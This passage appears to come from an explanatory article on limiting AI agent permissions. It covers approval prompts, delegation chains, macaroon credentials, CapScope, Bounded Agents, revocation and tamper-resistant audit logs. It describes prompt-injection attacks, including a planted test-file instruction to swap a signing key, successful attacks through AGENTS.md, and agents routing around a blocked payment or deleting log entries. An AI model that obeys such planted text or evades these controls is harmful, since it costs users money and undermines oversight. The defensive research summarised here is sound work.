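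Reusable rules remove repeated approval prompts, but people tend to write them too broadly. Many Claude Code users have a rule such as `python:*`, which lets the agent run any Python program and so do almost anything. In the experiment with the simulated day, participants who first set up four rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who answered every prompt. Maria's limit of 500 euros for one supplier is narrower and much safer.

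Another option is to ask only about costly or irreversible actions. The average benefit of a prompt, before counting the user's time, is roughly:

**benefit = p × c × d**

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the person catches the mistake, and d is the damage a wrong action would do. Suppose 1% of the assistant's 480-euro payments would go to the wrong account. If Maria catches 17% of bad requests, as the testers did early in a session, each prompt saves her 0.82 euros on average. If she catches 5%, it saves her 0.24 euros. When trivial prompts tire her, she catches fewer mistakes, so the important prompts save her less.

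An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions might not need to ask often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls would ask for approval roughly eight times. The estimate is rough because Claude classified each call individually, with little information about the surrounding systems. The harm from a deletion, for example, may depend on whether a backup exists.

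Undoing an agent's mistakes afterwards avoids approval prompts, but it works only when the effects can still be reversed. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a file system that shows an agent what it has changed and lets it reverse the changes. On a benchmark that included leaked credentials, 21.2% of tasks still ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval system, because nobody can take back a credential once the agent has sent it.

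A delay can make some actions reversible for a while. If the bank holds the assistant's payments until Friday, Maria can check the week's payments and cancel any that are wrong. But she has to remember to check, and her suppliers are paid later.

### From approving to watching

People who use agents a lot tend to approve fewer steps individually. In Anthropic's study, new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a change from checking every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, so most of this oversight may concern the quality of the work more than its safety.

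The agent can also stop on its own to consult the user. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice of approaches and 11% of the time it was to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

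Watching an agent work suits programming better than payments. A developer can often stop the agent and reverse a bad edit, but `pay` may finish before Maria can interrupt it. Watching also requires a record of what the agent did. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

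## What happens to the limits when an agent passes work to other agents?

Even if Maria approves a payment and the log records it, a different agent may send the money. Many systems split a task between an *orchestrator*, which plans the work, and *sub-agents*, which carry out parts of it with their own contexts and tools. Suppose Maria's assistant hands the payment to a sub-agent called `payer`. Maria has never heard of `payer`, and the bank has never dealt with it. Her limit of 500 euros for one supplier protects her only if it still applies when `payer` contacts the bank.

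### The chain from Maria to the bank

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in five layers: the user, the operator, the orchestrator, the sub-agents, and the services that carry out the agents' requests. Authority passes down from the user. In this errand, Maria gives authority to her assistant, which passes it to `payer` to use at the bank, all within her firm's policy. The path can branch or merge, for example when two orchestrators share a sub-agent.

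The basic rule for such a chain is *attenuation*. Each party may pass on the authority it holds, or less, but never more. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, expresses this as an operation on scopes with four parts. R is the set of resources an agent may use, A the kinds of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle. X lists pairs of actions that nobody may combine in one session. A sub-agent's scope combines its parent's scope with the scope defined for its role:

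**S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)**

When an agent passes work to another, the second agent gets only the permissions that the first agent holds and the second agent's role also allows, so permissions can only shrink. The prohibitions on both agents apply. Suppose the assistant may use Maria's mailbox, her address book and the payment service, and the role of `payer` covers the payment service and the tax office's website. Then `payer` gets only the payment service. If the firm forbids the assistant to read payroll and send outside mail in the same session, `payer` inherits that ban. Software outside the agents has to work out these limits, because an orchestrator that has read a malicious email might pass on too much access.

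A token that names both the user and the agent can also list further agents in the chain. But Muruaga points out that recording the chain doesn't narrow its permissions, so `payer` could be the third name on a token that still allows every payment. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that longer chains need several nested tokens, whose contents are fixed once issued. They propose keeping delegations in a graph that the authorization system consults at each request. The system could then check a condition such as "only inside the company network" when an agent tries to read mail.

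### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

The assistant could ask the bank for a narrower token each time it delegates, but this takes an extra exchange. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that any holder can narrow without contacting the service. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Computing the right code without the key is impractical, and the code doesn't reveal the key.

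Maria's payment could use a macaroon with two restrictions:

1. The bank chooses a secret root key K and an identifier, `grant-7f3a`. It computes the signature s0 from them and gives the identifier and s0 to Maria's banking app. This macaroon allows any payment from her account.
2. The app adds the supplier's account number as a restriction and computes s1, using s0 as the key. It gives the assistant the identifier, the restriction and s1, but not s0.
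3. The assistant adds a maximum amount, computes s2 with s1 as the key, and passes the result to `payer` without s1.

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "grant-7f3a")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "account = DE89370400440532013000")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 480.00 EUR")
```

`payer` now holds the identifier, the two restrictions and s2. When it requests a payment, the bank uses the identifier to look up K, recomputes the three codes and compares the last one with s2. It then checks that the request meets both restrictions.

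If `payer` deletes the limit on the amount, the bank will expect s1 as the signature. `payer` never received s1 and can't work backwards to it from s2. Changing 480 to 4,800 also fails, because the bank then calculates a different signature. `payer` can add a restriction of its own, such as an expiry time, by using s2 as the next key. Adding `amount <= 5000.00 EUR` wouldn't raise the limit, because every restriction has to hold.

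The protection works only if later holders can't get the earlier signatures. If the assistant saves its own macaroon in a folder that `payer` can read, `payer` can use it and ignore the 480-euro limit. Only the bank can check a macaroon, because checking requires K, and anyone with K can create macaroons with any restrictions they like. Birgisson and colleagues also outline a public-key version that avoids this problem.

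A restriction can require proof from a third party. For instance, Maria's app could require a recent confirmation from her firm's approval service, and the bank would refuse any payment without it.

Madden (2024) lists macaroons' lack of a formal standard among the reasons not to use them, but some agent designs have adopted them. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, which chooses a sub-agent's scope based on the meaning of its task. It uses macaroons to stop later agents from widening that scope, but the cryptography doesn't correct a first choice that is too broad.

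### Different rights for different sub-agents

A policy written for a whole task has to allow everything any of its agents needs. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) show why this is too coarse in *Authority Is Not a String*. In their example, a developer asks for a repair to a login module whose tests fail. One sub-agent, the runner, runs the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the code. An attacker has tampered with a test file so that it prints an official-looking instruction to replace a signing key in `src/auth/keys.py` with one that would let the attacker forge logins.

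The repair requires changes to the source code, so the task's policy must allow edits in that folder. If the runner shares that policy, it can make the edit requested in the note, even though its own job requires no editing.

Bouras and colleagues' system, CapScope, gives each agent its own permissions:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a model reads the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
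2. Ordinary software checks this prediction and freezes it as the ceiling for the whole task.
3. When the orchestrator creates a sub-agent, it proposes permissions for it. The software adds any that the role requires and drops everything outside the ceiling.
4. The harness checks each tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. It stores these permissions where the models can't change them.

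The runner can read and run the tests, but it can't write to any file. The orchestrator might also lack permission to edit files, yet it can grant that permission to the patcher. This is an exception to strict attenuation, under which an agent can pass on only permissions it holds. The orchestrator can grant permissions up to the task's ceiling, but its own actions are limited to a narrower list.

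Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three alternatives on five small Python repairs. They planted an attack in one of five places, such as a source comment or the test output, and ran each combination three times. All the agents used Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Repair succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 runs | 145 seconds |
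| One fixed policy against familiar dangers | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy hardly helped because the attacks relied on ordinary actions, such as running a script already in the project. CapScope didn't make the model harder to fool. An agent tried to carry out the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness usually blocked it.

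CapScope was slow partly because agents often repeated a blocked call. Five runs reached the 15-minute time limit, which raised the average well above the median of 208 seconds. Of the seven failed repairs, only two failed because the ceiling left out a necessary permission. In two others, the runner worked out the right edit but the orchestrator didn't pass it to the patcher. The remaining three had passing tests but ran out of time.

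All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that the harness loads automatically and the orchestrator normally reads. The orchestrator is an especially useful target for attackers because it proposes the other agents' permissions. Misleading text can influence those proposals but can't raise the permissions above the ceiling.

An agent can also influence the one that delegated to it. The runner can't edit the key, but it can report the note to the orchestrator, which might ask the patcher to make the change. Parisel therefore assumes that any two agents that communicate directly may influence each other, even if one only delegates to the other. None of the 15 attacks through test output succeeded against CapScope, but the test was small and used only one model. Separate permissions also don't control the project's own code, which runs during the tests.

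### When each agent keeps its limit but the total is too high

Maria allowed one payment of up to 500 euros. Suppose her assistant gives each of two sub-agents, `payer-1` and `payer-2`, its own grant with the same limits. Neither grant is broader than Maria's, so both satisfy the attenuation rule. But if both sub-agents pay the invoice, the supplier receives 960 euros, and at worst the two could send 1,000. Zhou and Zhang use a similar example in which two agents each buy an item when the user wanted only one.

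To prevent this, the system needs a record, shared by all the agents, that counts payments against Maria's original grant, not against each sub-agent's copy. Macaroons make this easier because every macaroon derived from hers still contains `grant-7f3a`, so the bank can keep one count for all of them. The system still needs both safeguards for a single grant, an indivisible reservation and a fixed identifier for retries.

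With these measures, the errand might go as follows:

| Time | What happens | Available from the 500 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | `payer-1` reserves 480 euros for the operation `invoice-1142` | 20 euros |
| 12:01 | `payer-2` requests 480 euros, and the bank refuses | 20 euros |
| 12:02 | `payer-1` sends the payment, but no confirmation arrives | 20 euros |
| 12:03 | `payer-1` sends it again with the same identifier, and the bank recognises the repeat | 20 euros |

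An agent can defeat the last step by making a new plan. After the timeout at 12:02, `payer-1` might conclude that bank transfers aren't working and ask `payer-2` to pay by card on the supplier's website. The card payment goes to another company under a new identifier, so nothing marks it as a repeat. The shared record can stop it only if card payments must also go through that record and the 480 euros are still recorded there as possibly spent.

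If the bank never received the first request, treating the money as spent blocks a payment that Maria wants. But if the system releases the reservation too early, she may pay twice. To avoid both problems, the system can ask the bank what happened before trying another route, but Zhou and Zhang note that only some services can report the outcome of an earlier request.

Bounded Agents sets several budgets at the start of a session, including one for irreversible effects and one for how many times agents may delegate. A sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used and can only add to it. Muruaga proves that under this rule, a sub-agent can never reach a resource its parent can't. The proof compares each agent with its parent, so it doesn't by itself limit what two sub-agents do together. If `payer-1` and `payer-2` both start with the same remaining budget, the software still has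 to deduct their payments from a single total.

### Forbidden combinations and unwanted contacts

Delegation can also spread a harmful combination of permissions across several agents. Bounded Agents sends every tool call through a gateway that records what has happened in the session. If an agent has read a confidential document, the gateway can block a later message to an outsider.

Muruaga proves that no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if two conditions hold. For each forbidden outcome, the list of prohibited pairs must include at least one pair that the outcome requires, and the gateway must decide on one action at a time. The first condition is hard to meet. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents with tools, a complete list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When a single pair was missing, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

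To simulate an agent under an attacker's full control, Muruaga also inserted the attacker's tool call into AgentDojo tasks after the agent's first legitimate call. Of 609 such attacks, 18 succeeded, and none of those 18 sent data or money out. In most of the 18, the attacker's action was the same kind of action the task needed, such as creating a calendar event. The restrictions lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

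These results mostly concern combinations of actions. To test delegation itself, Muruaga ran 99 constructed scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and the gateway made the expected decision in all of them. The design assumes that attackers can't compromise the gateway or its log. The gateway doesn't carry earlier actions over into a new session, so an agent could read a document in one session and send it out in the next.

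SAGA, a system by Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), controls which agents may contact each other. Each user registers her agents with a central service, the Provider, and sets a policy for who may contact them and for how long. The supplier's agent must go to the Provider before it can contact Maria's assistant, and the Provider applies Maria's policy. The assistant then creates a token for that agent, with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests (*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, 2026). When the token expires, the supplier's agent has to return to the Provider.

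Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with several models and agents in different parts of the world, and reported very little overhead. A limit on the number of requests doesn't restrict their content. Five permitted requests could be five questions about delivery dates or five demands for payment, so Maria's assistant still has to decide whether to act on each one. The contact rules also depend on the Provider, which stores the agents' records and applies the users' policies.

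### Cancelling a grant partway through

What Maria achieves by cancelling her grant depends on how far the errand has got:

| When she cancels | What this can prevent | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Before `payer` sends the request | The payment, if the bank checks that the grant is still valid | Nothing has happened yet |
| After the request, with the outcome unknown | A retry | The first transfer, unless the bank can still stop it |
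| After an agent has sent her data to someone else | Further access to the source | The copy that the recipient already has |

In the second case, the system should keep the 480 euros reserved even though the grant is no longer valid. Otherwise Maria might issue a new grant for the same invoice while the first payment is still on its way. In the third case, her firm may still be able to control copies in its own systems, such as a sub-agent's notes, but it can't recall an email that the supplier has received.

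Macaroons offer several ways to cancel access. They take so little computation to create that each can expire within seconds. A macaroon can also require fresh proof from a service that tracks cancelled grants. Or the bank can stop accepting the root key for `grant-7f3a`, which disables the assistant's macaroon, `payer`'s macaroon and any others derived from them.

Cancelling everything further down a chain can go too far when agents share a specialist. Suppose Ines's payroll assistant also uses `payer`. If Maria cancels her assistant's grant and the system shuts down every agent below it, Ines can't pay salaries. *VERA* (2026) proposes a narrower rule. When someone withdraws a delegation e from the graph of delegations G, the agents that lose their authority are:

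**reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})**

Here reach(G) is the set of agents with at least one valid chain to an original source of authority. The backslash means "without". `payer` keeps its authority because the chain from Ines doesn't pass through the delegation Maria cancelled. In tests that replayed signed delegation records, VERA preserved access in all 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid chain and a full cascade would have cut the agent off.

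The formula identifies which agents lose all their authority, but `payer` must also lose the part that came from Maria. It should still be able to pay salaries for Ines but not touch Maria's account, so each request must show which chain it relies on. The rule also assumes that one valid chain is enough. If the firm required both women to consent to a payment, `payer` would have to stop as soon as either of them withdrew.

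### Tracing the payment back to Maria

Suppose Maria disputes the payment a month later, and the bank's log shows only that `payer` sent 480 euros. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that a record of delegation must state, for every step, what someone authorised, under what conditions, and who remained accountable. The macaroon can't supply all of this. Its signature proves that nobody removed a restriction, but it doesn't identify who added each one or who presented the macaroon.

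A usable record of Maria's errand might look like this:

```
1  grant       Maria -> invoice-assistant
               one payment to supplier, at most 500 EUR, until 13:00
2  delegation  invoice-assistant -> payer, under entry 1
               one payment to supplier, at most 480 EUR
3  approval    Maria, for entry 4
               480 EUR to DE89370400440532013000
4  request     payer -> bank, under entries 2 and 3
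               operation invoice-1142, policy version 12
               account from address book, amount from email
5  outcome     bank: accepted, transaction 77120
```

The references between entries let an investigator follow the payment back to Maria and check that each grant fits inside the one before it. The policy version matters because the firm may have changed its rules since the payment. Entry 4 records where the account number and the amount came from. If the email was fraudulent, the investigator can see that Maria authorised the payment but that a stranger supplied the amount. The last entry shows whether the payment completed or timed out.

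The record also has to resist tampering, including by the agents it describes. In Bounded Agents, the gateway writes an entry before it allows an action, and blocks the action if it can't reach the log. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing or deleting an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Deleting the most recent entries leaves a shorter but still valid chain, so Muruaga recommends storing the log where nobody can delete entries and regularly publishing the latest hash elsewhere. If the last hash was published at noon, someone who managed to delete entries 4 and 5 at 12:05 could remove the payment from the record without breaking the chain.
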